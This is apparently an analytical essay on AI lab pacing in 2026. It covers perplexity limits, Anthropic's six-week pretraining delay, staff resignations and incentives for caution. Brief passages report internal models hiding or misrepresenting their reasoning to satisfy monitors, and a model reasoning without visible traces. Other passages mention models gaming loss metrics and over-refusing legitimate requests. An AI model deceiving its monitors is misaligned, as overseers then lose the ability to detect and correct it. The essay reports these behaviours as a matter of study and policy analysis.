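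*Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts real text, and a lower number is better. If a model always gives the word that actually comes next a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10. If further training raises that probability to 1 in 8, its perplexity falls to 8. In practice the probabilities vary, so perplexity is calculated from an average. The *pretraining loss* is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text, and perplexity is e raised to the power of that loss.

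Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures and admitted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of its progress. This disadvantage is modest, but OpenAI can't take the information back. On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Constantin pointed out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obey it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

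Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Kaplan first objected that perplexity measures only pretraining, so it misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137 to o3's 149, so a limit could have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网 reported these figures in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Kaplan also argued that a lab could easily make its loss look worse without weakening its model. And a limit on pretraining alone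 would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents.

OpenAI's history supports the first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that the company's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have permitted nearly everything OpenAI achieved up to late 2025. It would have restricted the company much more since then, because its pretraining has improved greatly from GPT-5.3 onwards.

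In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to estimate the effect of a limit on perplexity from open-weight models. Among models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (plausible range 35 to 75 per cent). If the leading labs are similar, a limit on perplexity could at most halve their rate of improvement. Ivanov was unsure that they are, especially because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

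Researchers at the AI Futures Project thought the idea of limiting pre-training perplexity was worthwhile despite its weaknesses. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) illustrated cheating with a model trained never to write the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs in real text. Auditors would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also worried that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. A lab that broke the agreement, or waited for it to expire, could then use all of those methods together and quickly catch up with where it would have been without the limit.

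Besides loss, Kaplan wanted labs to track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Labs would find it harder to cheat on this broader set of measures, but also harder to agree on it. A shared limit could give labs the trust in one another that they lacked in the race models, if someone reliable verified that they kept to it. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could do that if other labs accepted them. Until there is a limit and someone to enforce it, though, a lab gives up very little by supporting the idea.

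### What carried on

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the pretraining delay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra at about the same time. Both were among the most capable models anyone had sold. 机器之心 noticed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2. OpenAI's figures also include an unreleased model from November, which had a better pretraining result than GPT-6.2 Astra.

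The first Astra release also made one kind of monitoring harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is one of the few ways to notice that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, found that Astra appeared able to solve hard competition mathematics without writing out any reasoning, whereas earlier models could manage only basic word problems that way. Marcus quoted him and others who were dismayed that OpenAI had released such a model so soon after its pause. Less than three months later, Altman and Brockman proposed that the first shared limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They may have learned from Astra, but by that standard there was at least a case for holding Astra back.

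Anthropic loosened some of its safeguards in the same period, after customers complained that the first versions of its Fable and Mythos models refused too many legitimate requests. Anthropic said safeguards in the updated versions would interrupt medical and biological questions 85 per cent less often, and that some users would see about 60 per cent fewer interruptions over cybersecurity. If most of the old interruptions were mistakes, the change may have made the models more useful without making them much more dangerous. But Anthropic made it in response to customers, within weeks of raising its estimate of the risk from its models.

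Work on AI that improves AI also continued. Amodei wrote in September that this process had begun at Anthropic and across the industry, and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all". The 14-day wait slows this work a little. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on such work.

Neither company gave up its plans to sell shares. Anthropic listed on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). OpenAI was at an earlier stage of preparation in September. Some Anthropic investors had reportedly wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe, but he did not comply. However, Anthropic now has new investors who expect growth, so it will find a long pause harder to justify than a short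 one.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Comparing them with Google DeepMind and Meta could help show whether a lab responds to the danger or mainly to its own embarrassment. Employees of Google DeepMind and Meta signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, and Meta also had incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours.

There is little other evidence for comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with Google and Meta. Most press coverage of pauses concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but that is only weak evidence that Google and Meta did nothing. Both have been public companies for many years and earn most of their money from advertising, so they had no share offering to prepare for in 2026 and less reason to publicize a pause. Pauses are also easy for outsiders to miss. Anthropic's lasted several weeks and became public only after it had begun. A lab that had no incident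 of its own but gave up training time because of what happened at OpenAI would be better evidence for the effect of awareness than anything OpenAI or Anthropic did that summer.

### Did the alarm cause the restraint?

Awareness of risk very probably led to the summer's pauses. Each pause followed an incident or a worrying test result within weeks, and each company named that as the reason. Neither company had an obvious commercial motive to stop training, although OpenAI may have feared losing more of its worried researchers if it continued. Anthropic's risk report, published when OpenAI's much worse incident was already well known, suggests that Anthropic responded less to a rival's problems than to its own. Similarly, OpenAI responded slowly to the deaths that people had linked to Character.AI.

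Anthropic started moving its 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. The July incidents therefore can't have started that effort, though they may have added to it.

The delay in November is harder to explain. Amodei was emphatic that it was "not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern that one had happened. Yet in September he had named the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. These statements are compatible, because the attack could have persuaded him that Anthropic needed a higher standard, and the company could then have found in November that its next model would not meet it. The attack would then have been an indirect cause of the delay, and awareness of risk would have had a lasting effect on Anthropic's safety priorities. Amodei's account fits this explanation, but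 several others also fit the delay.

One possible motive for the delay is protecting a valuable asset. Anthropic wanted the time "primarily" to improve security around its weights and the model's alignment. A thief who copied the weights could use the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards, but would also take something that had cost the company a fortune to develop. A business with no interest in catastrophic risk might also delay a project for a few weeks to improve its security. The alignment work is somewhat stronger evidence that Anthropic prioritized safety, though customers also want agents that follow instructions.

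Expected regulation could also have influenced Anthropic. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that proposed a federal law, and he presented the company's measures as first steps towards following it voluntarily. Lotz noted that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that already works with embedded evaluators has an advantage if Congress makes everybody accept them, so Anthropic could expect some benefit in return for what it gave up. This doesn't make the measures insincere, and Anthropic had called for regulation long before 2026.

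Anthropic's reputation among safety researchers had also suffered that autumn. Several prominent ones had broken with the company, and days before its market debut a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Nolan reported that shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after Amodei's announcement. Anthropic could not have known that they would rise, and the delay may not have been the cause, because rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough were also circulating. Still, the share price is not evidence that Anthropic made a sacrifice.

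The delay might also have been partly a normal gap between two projects. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement on the forum LessWrong as *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A reader there asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Kaplan's charts appeared four days later and gave this suspicion some support, because they show that Anthropic had a much stronger pretrained model in November. Another reader replied that faking such a public statement would be very risky, because an employee who knew better could expose it. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic lied about the delay, but a weaker reason to think the delay disrupted its plans much.

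Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, took a similarly mixed view of Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times its decisions are forced by circumstances outsiders cannot easily see.

One good reason to give Anthropic more credit is that its written policy probably did not require the November delay. It had dropped its general promise to pause in February, and its remaining promises do not apply when a less careful rival is close behind, which fits Amodei's own description of the race. The company therefore did more than it had promised, which is the opposite of decoupling. The staff transfers also support giving it more credit, since people who improve pretraining and reinforcement learning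 are scarce and a business that cared only about speed would keep them where they were. However, some of them may spend their time repairing practice tasks, which would make the models better products as well as safer ones.

### How large is six weeks?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up almost half of Anthropic's lead if it were three months ahead of its nearest rival, and would put it behind if it were only a month ahead. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so six weeks is usually at least 12 per cent of that lead, and 23 per cent if the lead is six months.

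These figures apply if rivals continue at full speed. OpenAI had interrupted its training twice since August, the first time for two weeks. If a rival has recently lost about as much time as Anthropic, waiting sets Anthropic back little or not at all relative to that rival. Both labs have slowed, which is good news for anyone worried about the race. But this also makes the delay weaker evidence of what Anthropic would sacrifice if it slowed down alone.

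A six-week delay in starting pretraining also need not set progress back six weeks. Anthropic can use the chips for reinforcement learning or to serve customers. Such chips are valuable; in September, demand for Astra was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Researchers can also use the delay to improve their methods, so that the training run goes better, which is the catching up that Larsen and colleagues described. Since Anthropic already has an unreleased model much better than Fable 5.2, customers may not notice the delay until the generation after that model.

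Six weeks is short compared with the time that safety research might need. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Six weeks is 6 to 12 per cent of that extra time, and less than 3 per cent of the 51-month gap between racing and the cooperative pace in Gan's model.

The effect of the 14-day wait depends on how Anthropic applies it, since the company decides which models count as advancing the frontier. If it trained four such models a year (an invented figure), the waits would total 56 days. But its researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait, so they would lose only the new model's advantage over it.

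Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued after the August pause that pacing should mean taking "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard of safety, rather than delaying for a fixed period. On that view, what Anthropic does in January matters more than the six-week delay. If its security or alignment still falls short of the standard it set, and a rival has just released a stronger model, a further delay would be far better evidence of its priorities than the first one. The embedded evaluators should be able to report whether Anthropic met the standard, if it lets them publish their findings.

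## Why does a lab full of worried people keep going?

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down for a few weeks at a time in 2026, then went on building systems that many of their staff fear. In September, Nolan reported that Samuel Marks of Anthropic attributed this to commercial pressure and the fear that "less responsible" competitors would otherwise build such systems first. That fear makes concern about safety a reason to go faster. Employees who reject this reasoning can protest, resign or threaten to resign, and their influence depends on how badly the company needs them.

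### The case for staying in front

Anthropic has argued in some detail that a careful lab must lead. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape the character of its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's strategy "a calculated bet". They write that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

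One argument for continuing is that a pause by a single lab would achieve little. Stephen Downes, commenting on Amodei's September essay, repeats Anthropic's remark that such a pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries, saying "We can't pause" because the Chinese won't, Axios reported.

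A lab at the frontier can also do research that others can't. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argued that some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. It added that if such models are very dangerous, researchers will need to study them to prove it. Amodei later wrote that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Events in the summer of 2026 give this view some support, because a swarm of agents attacked another company and no chatbot from 2023 could have taken part.

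A leading lab also has more influence. Askell and Carlsmith describe commercial success as central to Anthropic's mission because it pays for frontier research and gives the company more say over policy and industry norms. Other labs did adopt safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first one.

In November 2026, Amodei argued that the risk of an AI disaster depends on the choices of the people who build it, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. A careful company, he argued, could therefore make the total risk lower than it would be if that company didn't exist. This is a demanding standard, because it counts any harm Anthropic does by making its rivals hurry. Amodei acknowledged that although a leading company can do more to pull others towards better practices, being ahead "also accelerates the field".

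### How fear becomes a reason for speed

In the simple race between two firms, both agreed about the danger, and greater fear always gave them more reason to be careful. This no longer holds if a lab believes it is safer than its rival.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lab thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if it builds the decisive system first and 20 per cent if its rival does. If racing raises the lab's chance of being first from 30 to 60 per cent, it lowers the total chance of catastrophe from 17 to 14 per cent. Somebody who comes to believe that a catastrophe would be twice as bad will value that three-point reduction twice as much, and so will have a stronger reason to race.

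But this assumes the rival doesn't react. If the rival hurries too, and the haste adds five percentage points to the danger whoever wins, the total danger is 19 per cent and the lab has made things worse. Racing helps only if the extra danger is below three points. Being more afraid can't settle whether racing helps, because fear magnifies the benefit and the harm equally.

The result also depends heavily on how dangerous the lab thinks its rival's system would be. If that system would have a 12 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe instead of 20 per cent, racing lowers the total risk by only 0.6 percentage points, even if the rival doesn't react. If both labs race because each thinks it is the careful one, neither gains much advantage, and the main effect is more danger.

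### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, later led a research infrastructure team, and quit around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) grants that the company's founders were sincere and that Amodei cares about the world. But he worries that people who believe Anthropic will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier for them to justify compromises on safety. He was gradually disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that might make Anthropic fall behind.

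In his account, Anthropic was first unsure whether to do capability research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. The company's 2023 document supports the earlier part of this history. Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish capability research because it did not want to speed up progress. It had also trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research until public models came closer to matching it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a harsher charge that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models.

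Zarkesh gives two examples of safety policies being abandoned under competition. One is the promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026. The other is Anthropic's decision to end *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which an AI company does not store what certain customers send to its models. Anthropic later reversed that decision. Stored records can help a company detect misuse, but business customers value privacy, so their demands seem to have outweighed a safety measure.

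Zarkesh's more original point is that Anthropic has an incentive to keep thinking badly of its rivals, because it justifies its speed partly by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. In the example above, a lab that revised its estimate of the rival from 20 per cent to 12 would lose most of its reason to race. He thinks this affects individuals too, because people who see themselves as altruists find it painful to consider that their work may do harm. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pushing ahead.

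Zarkesh also gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for its research, its work on regulation and the sacrifices it made in late 2026, including the delay to its next model. Those sacrifices suggest that Anthropic will risk its position, but only for very strong reasons. He still doubts that the company's overall effect has been good, because he thinks it has accelerated the race and made cooperation harder. Nobody can measure that effect, since it depends on what OpenAI, Google and Chinese labs would have done without Anthropic. Zarkesh is also only one former employee, and he changed his mind further during three months of conversations outside the company. But he is unusually frank about his own motivated reasoning, and his argument doesn't depend on anybody at Anthropic being insincere.

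### Telling a sound bet from an excuse

A lab that sincerely wants to reduce risk and a lab that wants an excuse can both argue that careful labs must lead, but they should behave differently, most obviously in how they use a lead. A lead makes the world safer only if the lab uses some of the extra time for precautions, so a lab that always finds a reason to save its lead for later is using the argument badly. Anthropic's November delay did use some of its lead, although its rivals had recently lost time as well.

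A sound bet also needs a condition for giving it up. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but in that passage he names no result that would persuade him. The 2023 document was stricter in one respect, since it said the company should assume that it might face an unsolvable safety problem unless it had enough evidence otherwise, because the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, now says that the company has no plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to find one. A lab that takes its own rule seriously should be able to say how much longer it would continue in that position before stopping. Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the labs, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

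Zarkesh's letter suggests watching how a lab responds when a rival behaves well. He called OpenAI's publication of its perplexity figures "a true olive branch", because OpenAI gave up closely guarded information with no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. He also predicted that any shared limit would face reasonable objections, and that even Anthropic might struggle to separate them from its own interests. Eight days after the letter was published, Jared Kaplan reciprocated by releasing Anthropic's figures, but argued against using perplexity as the limit. His objections were good, and outside researchers partly shared them. Anthropic will face a harder test if a workable limit would disadvantage it more than OpenAI.

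Outside checks matter because a lab is a poor judge of its own carefulness. In notes on the 2023 document titled *Anthropic*, Matuschak objected that it said nothing about how other labs would react or about incentives, although the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous pressure to accelerate. Amodei has since been more open about the pressure. In a January 2026 essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilisation finds it very hard to restrain, and called this "the trap". In another passage, reproduced in Lockwood's *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he said the race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of autonomous AI and that legislation was the only solution. Someone who believes this should want rules that bind his own company too. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of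 Technology*, nevertheless read the January essay as a commitment to keep racing because others would go ahead regardless.

The weakest premise is that powerful AI is coming anyway. Powerful AI would probably still arrive if any one lab stopped, but each lab that continues for this reason helps make the premise true for the others. Askell and Carlsmith concede that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop AI more cautiously and under less commercial pressure. A careful lab that believes this has a duty to work for coordination as well as to compete.

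### What employees told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, for Axios, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates. Some thought the problems fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misrepresented it to satisfy human monitors.

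Researchers and employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and pointed to a delay in pretraining a recent model.

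More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, and neither company denied in its reply that the debates were happening. But readers can't tell how many of the sources were current employees, how many came from each company, or whether they had seen the tests they described. People who talk to reporters are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. The report is good evidence of a serious internal dispute, but we can't infer much from it about what most of the two companies' thousands of employees think. In February, before the summer's incidents, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* found that most people at the leading AI companies were still optimistic about steering the technology.

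The complaint about executives seems to conflict with Marks's observation that more senior employees are more concerned. Coxon may explain part of the difference. In a post quoted by Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear privately. Junior staff who hear only the public version and then see another launch could easily conclude that their leaders aren't worried. It is also possible that senior researchers are frightened and the people in charge of revenue are not.

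Some of Mills's sources suggested keeping the best models inside the companies. That would look like a costly action, because the lab would give up sales. But Anthropic's spokesperson was right that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Unreleased models took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a lab can use a withheld model to speed up its own research. Withholding a model from customers shows restraint only if the lab also limits its own use of the model.

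### A petition that executives signed

The largest public action by lab employees was the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that automated AI research could carry progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the US government to support work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on 28 July in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The number soon reached 1,171 and had passed 1,300 by early September.

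Company leaders signed the text too, including Amodei and Kaplan from Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen. It contains no demands on employers, so a company could endorse it without changing anything. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment and said he would like labs to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved.

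The petition did divide Meta. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reported that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published his opposition the same day and argued that predictions of AI doom and centralised control were more dangerous. Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the petition. Other sceptics suspected that companies losing their lead wanted regulators to change the rules.

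The petition's main value may be that it let rivals learn each other's views. Leaders who are worried about AI risk will still race if they doubt that their competitors are worried too. After July, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic knew that their counterparts had publicly backed the option of slowing down. Schulman said he signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. That makes an agreement easier to propose, but signing the petition doesn't show that anyone would keep to an agreement.

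### Coxon and Benton

Coxon, a 27-year-old pretraining researcher, announced his resignation on 8 September and said he was leaving the industry. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and his first shares would have vested in another two. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios, although he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing.

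Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was worried about the future: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he thought the labs' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed, saying he believed Anthropic was "trying its best".

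According to Fortune (2026), more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, and the main differences this time were the post's reach and a more receptive political climate. More than 100 million people saw the posts overnight. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders quickly responded to the resignation by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

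Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR, the independent evaluator. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that many of his former colleagues were "terrified" by the systems they were building. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as serious as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. He wanted stricter reporting of incidents and near misses, and independent checks on whether companies meet minimum standards. He also noted that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would currently risk breaking antitrust law.

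### What gives staff leverage, and what weakens it

An internal protest can give managers information they lack or make a decision awkward to defend. Leaders who already accept the danger, as many at Anthropic do, have less to learn from it. A resignation takes a skilled person from the company, may encourage others to leave, and draws outside attention. Threatening to resign can be more effective than resigning, because managers can still prevent the loss by giving way. Managers can easily ignore one researcher's threat, but it is harder to ignore a threat from the hundred people who understand a training run, because their departure could delay the next model by months.

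OpenAI's staff showed this power in November 2023. After the board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned, and Altman was back within days. A pending sale of employee shares gave many of them a financial reason to want him back. No comparable group at a frontier lab has threatened to leave unless the company delays a model.

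Equity makes it expensive to carry out a threat to resign, because an employee who leaves too early forfeits unvested shares, while the shares of those who stay gain value when the company grows. Axios noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had presumably done so after their stock vested. Anthropic's stock market listing could make resigning either harder or easier, because staff now have more to lose if the price falls, but those who can sell their shares can afford to leave.

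Loyalty and shared beliefs also help keep worried people working. Zarkesh found it hard to recognise his own biases while surrounded by intelligent, well-intentioned people who shared them. Confidentiality agreements limit what employees who object can reveal, so outsiders often hear a general warning without the evidence for it.

Benton described a dilemma that keeps many safety researchers in place. Less conscientious people will take over if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. The case for having a careful lab rests on the same argument and has the same weakness. A thousand employees can each be right that their own departure would change little, even though the company could not continue if they all left together. Coxon told his former colleagues that the choice was to "put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'" or to call for different conditions.

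The fear of replacement is still reasonable. When a worried researcher leaves, the remaining staff are on average a little less worried, and managers lose someone who could have objected at the next launch review. A safety specialist is probably harder to replace as an objector than a pretraining researcher, though losing the pretraining researcher slows the company more. Benton partly avoided this problem by choosing METR, where an evaluator may be able to examine the labs from outside. Coxon reached a much larger audience after giving up any influence inside the company.

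### Legal protection for people who speak up

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws focus on illegal conduct, and many of AI's dangers were not yet regulated.

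California has since met part of this request. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. Employees can also report violations of the act. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

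The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It does not give them a right to tell a journalist. It probably would not cover a pretraining researcher who, like Coxon, has a general fear that the race will end badly. It probably would not cover most of what Mills's sources told her either, which helps to explain why they stayed anonymous. The European Union's whistleblower directive protects some disclosures to the public, but it covers breaches of EU law, not lawful conduct that an employee thinks is reckless.

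### Can any decision be traced to staff pressure?

The clearest cases of companies responding to concerns required little commercial sacrifice. OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, after the agreements became public and caused an outcry. OpenAI and Anthropic quickly endorsed the July petition. Neither decision delayed a product or took computing power from capability work.

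The summer's training pauses may be a more important case of concern changing what the companies did. Nolan wrote that the companies took steps to pause partly in response to the growing concerns behind the July petition. This is plausible, but she cites no document or decision-maker for it, and the companies gave the incidents as their reason. The petition and the pauses both came within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack could have led to both without one causing the other.

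Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report noting that Amodei's call came just days after Coxon's resignation. Yet Amodei gave two reasons for the call, and neither was pressure from staff. His promise to admit outside evaluators also resembles what Benton had asked for the day before, and he named METR as an example. People inside the company, perhaps including Benton before he left, had probably been discussing the idea for some time, since Anthropic is unlikely to have decided to give outsiders such access overnight.

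Mills's article also did not cause Anthropic's November delay, if the pretraining delay that the company's spokesperson mentioned was the one Amodei announced six days later. The internal arguments she described could have contributed to the delay. A company has little reason to admit that its staff forced a decision, and an employee who persuades a manager in private leaves no public trace. To establish that staff pressure mattered, an investigator would need a dated demand from employees, records showing that leaders had planned to go ahead, and a change of plan that isn't explained by an incident or a regulator's action.

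Meta may offer a better test of employee pressure than either OpenAI or Anthropic. Amodei and Pachocki already agreed with the petition, so their companies might have slowed without their employees pushing for it. Zuckerberg rejected the petition publicly. If Meta gave up training time for safety while he still held that view, pressure from its worried scientists would be a much more convincing explanation than at the other two companies.

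## When do customers, recruits, investors and governments make caution pay?

A careful firm gives up less in a race if somebody rewards it for being careful. In the illustration with two firms and a prize of 100, suppose each careful firm receives an extra sum R, whether or not it wins. If L is a firm's own loss in a disaster, the firm does better by taking care when 0.12L is more than 30 − R against a careful rival, or when 0.03L is more than 30 − R against a fast one. Setting R at 15 halves the value of L above which a firm takes care, from 250 to 125 against a careful rival and from 1,000 to 500 against a fast one. If R is above 30, a firm takes care even if it has no fear of a disaster.

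Fear of AI risk has little effect on a firm whose rival is racing, because the firm's own caution hardly lowers the risk. Rewards for caution still work, because the firm gets them whatever its rival does. But customers, recruits, investors and governments can reward only the caution they can see, and they mostly reward the kinds that benefit them.

A firm that is cautious because others reward it for caution is not showing safety priority, which requires a sacrifice. Its caution still protects people just as well, at least while the reward lasts.

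### Recruits and published principles

Ahmed and Jia (2024) argue in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices* that firms adopt responsible AI principles partly to attract scientists. AI scientists are scarce and many want their work to do good, so a firm that badly needs them has to offer more than money.

Ahmed and Jia started with 8,734 firms that had an AI patent or had posted at least five AI job adverts in 2019. Research assistants searched the web for each firm's official principles on responsible AI, and found them at only 125 firms, or 1.4 per cent. Ahmed and Jia measured demand for scientists by counting adverts for AI jobs that required a PhD, averaged over the previous three years.

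A one-unit rise in that demand, on a logarithmic scale, was associated with 22 per cent higher odds of having published principles. The association was similar for demand for specialists in deep learning, the scarcest group, but not statistically significant for demand for other AI scientists. Firms whose scientists wrote more papers with university researchers, who do most of the research on responsible AI, were also more likely to have principles.

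Awareness might explain these results as well as bargaining power does. A firm that does a lot of AI research may know more about the harm AI can cause, and the amount of AI research a firm published did predict whether it had principles. Ahmed and Jia report that this link disappeared once they took demand for deep learning scientists into account. They also found no link between principles and AI patents, although inventors who apply AI should know something about its dangers too. But firms that publish research tend to be the ones that hire researchers, which makes the two explanations hard to separate with only 496 observations. The sample was that small because most of the 8,734 firms lacked the necessary financial data.

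The study recorded whether a firm had published principles, but not whether it followed them. The principles were also similar, mostly covering privacy, transparency, fairness and bias. A firm could easily copy another's text, and a recruit reading both could not tell which firm intended to follow it. Ahmed and Jia note that many firms cut their AI ethics teams during layoffs, so a firm's principles can stay published after the people who were supposed to apply them have gone.

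Principles sometimes affect what companies do. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon contract, citing a conflict with its recently introduced AI principles. Its employees had protested against an earlier military project. Google might not have won the contract, so nobody knows how much it gave up, but the principles gave the protesters a standard to hold the company to.

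Recruits can reward only what they can learn about before they accept a job. They can read a firm's principles and find out whether it sells to the military, but they can't see how long it tests its models. Their influence also depends on their scarcity. If AI systems take over more of the research, labs will need fewer scientists and have less reason to please them.

### Reputation as a selling point

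All 16 practitioners in Wang and colleagues' study named fear of bad press as a major reason for companies to take responsible AI seriously. Several found it useful to keep a list of other companies' public failures, and one called this the most effective argument. OpenAI's slow reaction to Character.AI's troubles suggests that this argument doesn't always work.

Companies may also hide good work because they fear bad press, and customers cannot reward work they don't know about. One participant's company worked on responsible AI but avoided doing anything visible, in case journalists criticised it for falling short. Good press seemed to motivate companies much less than bad press, although one organisation tried to live up to an ethics award it had won.

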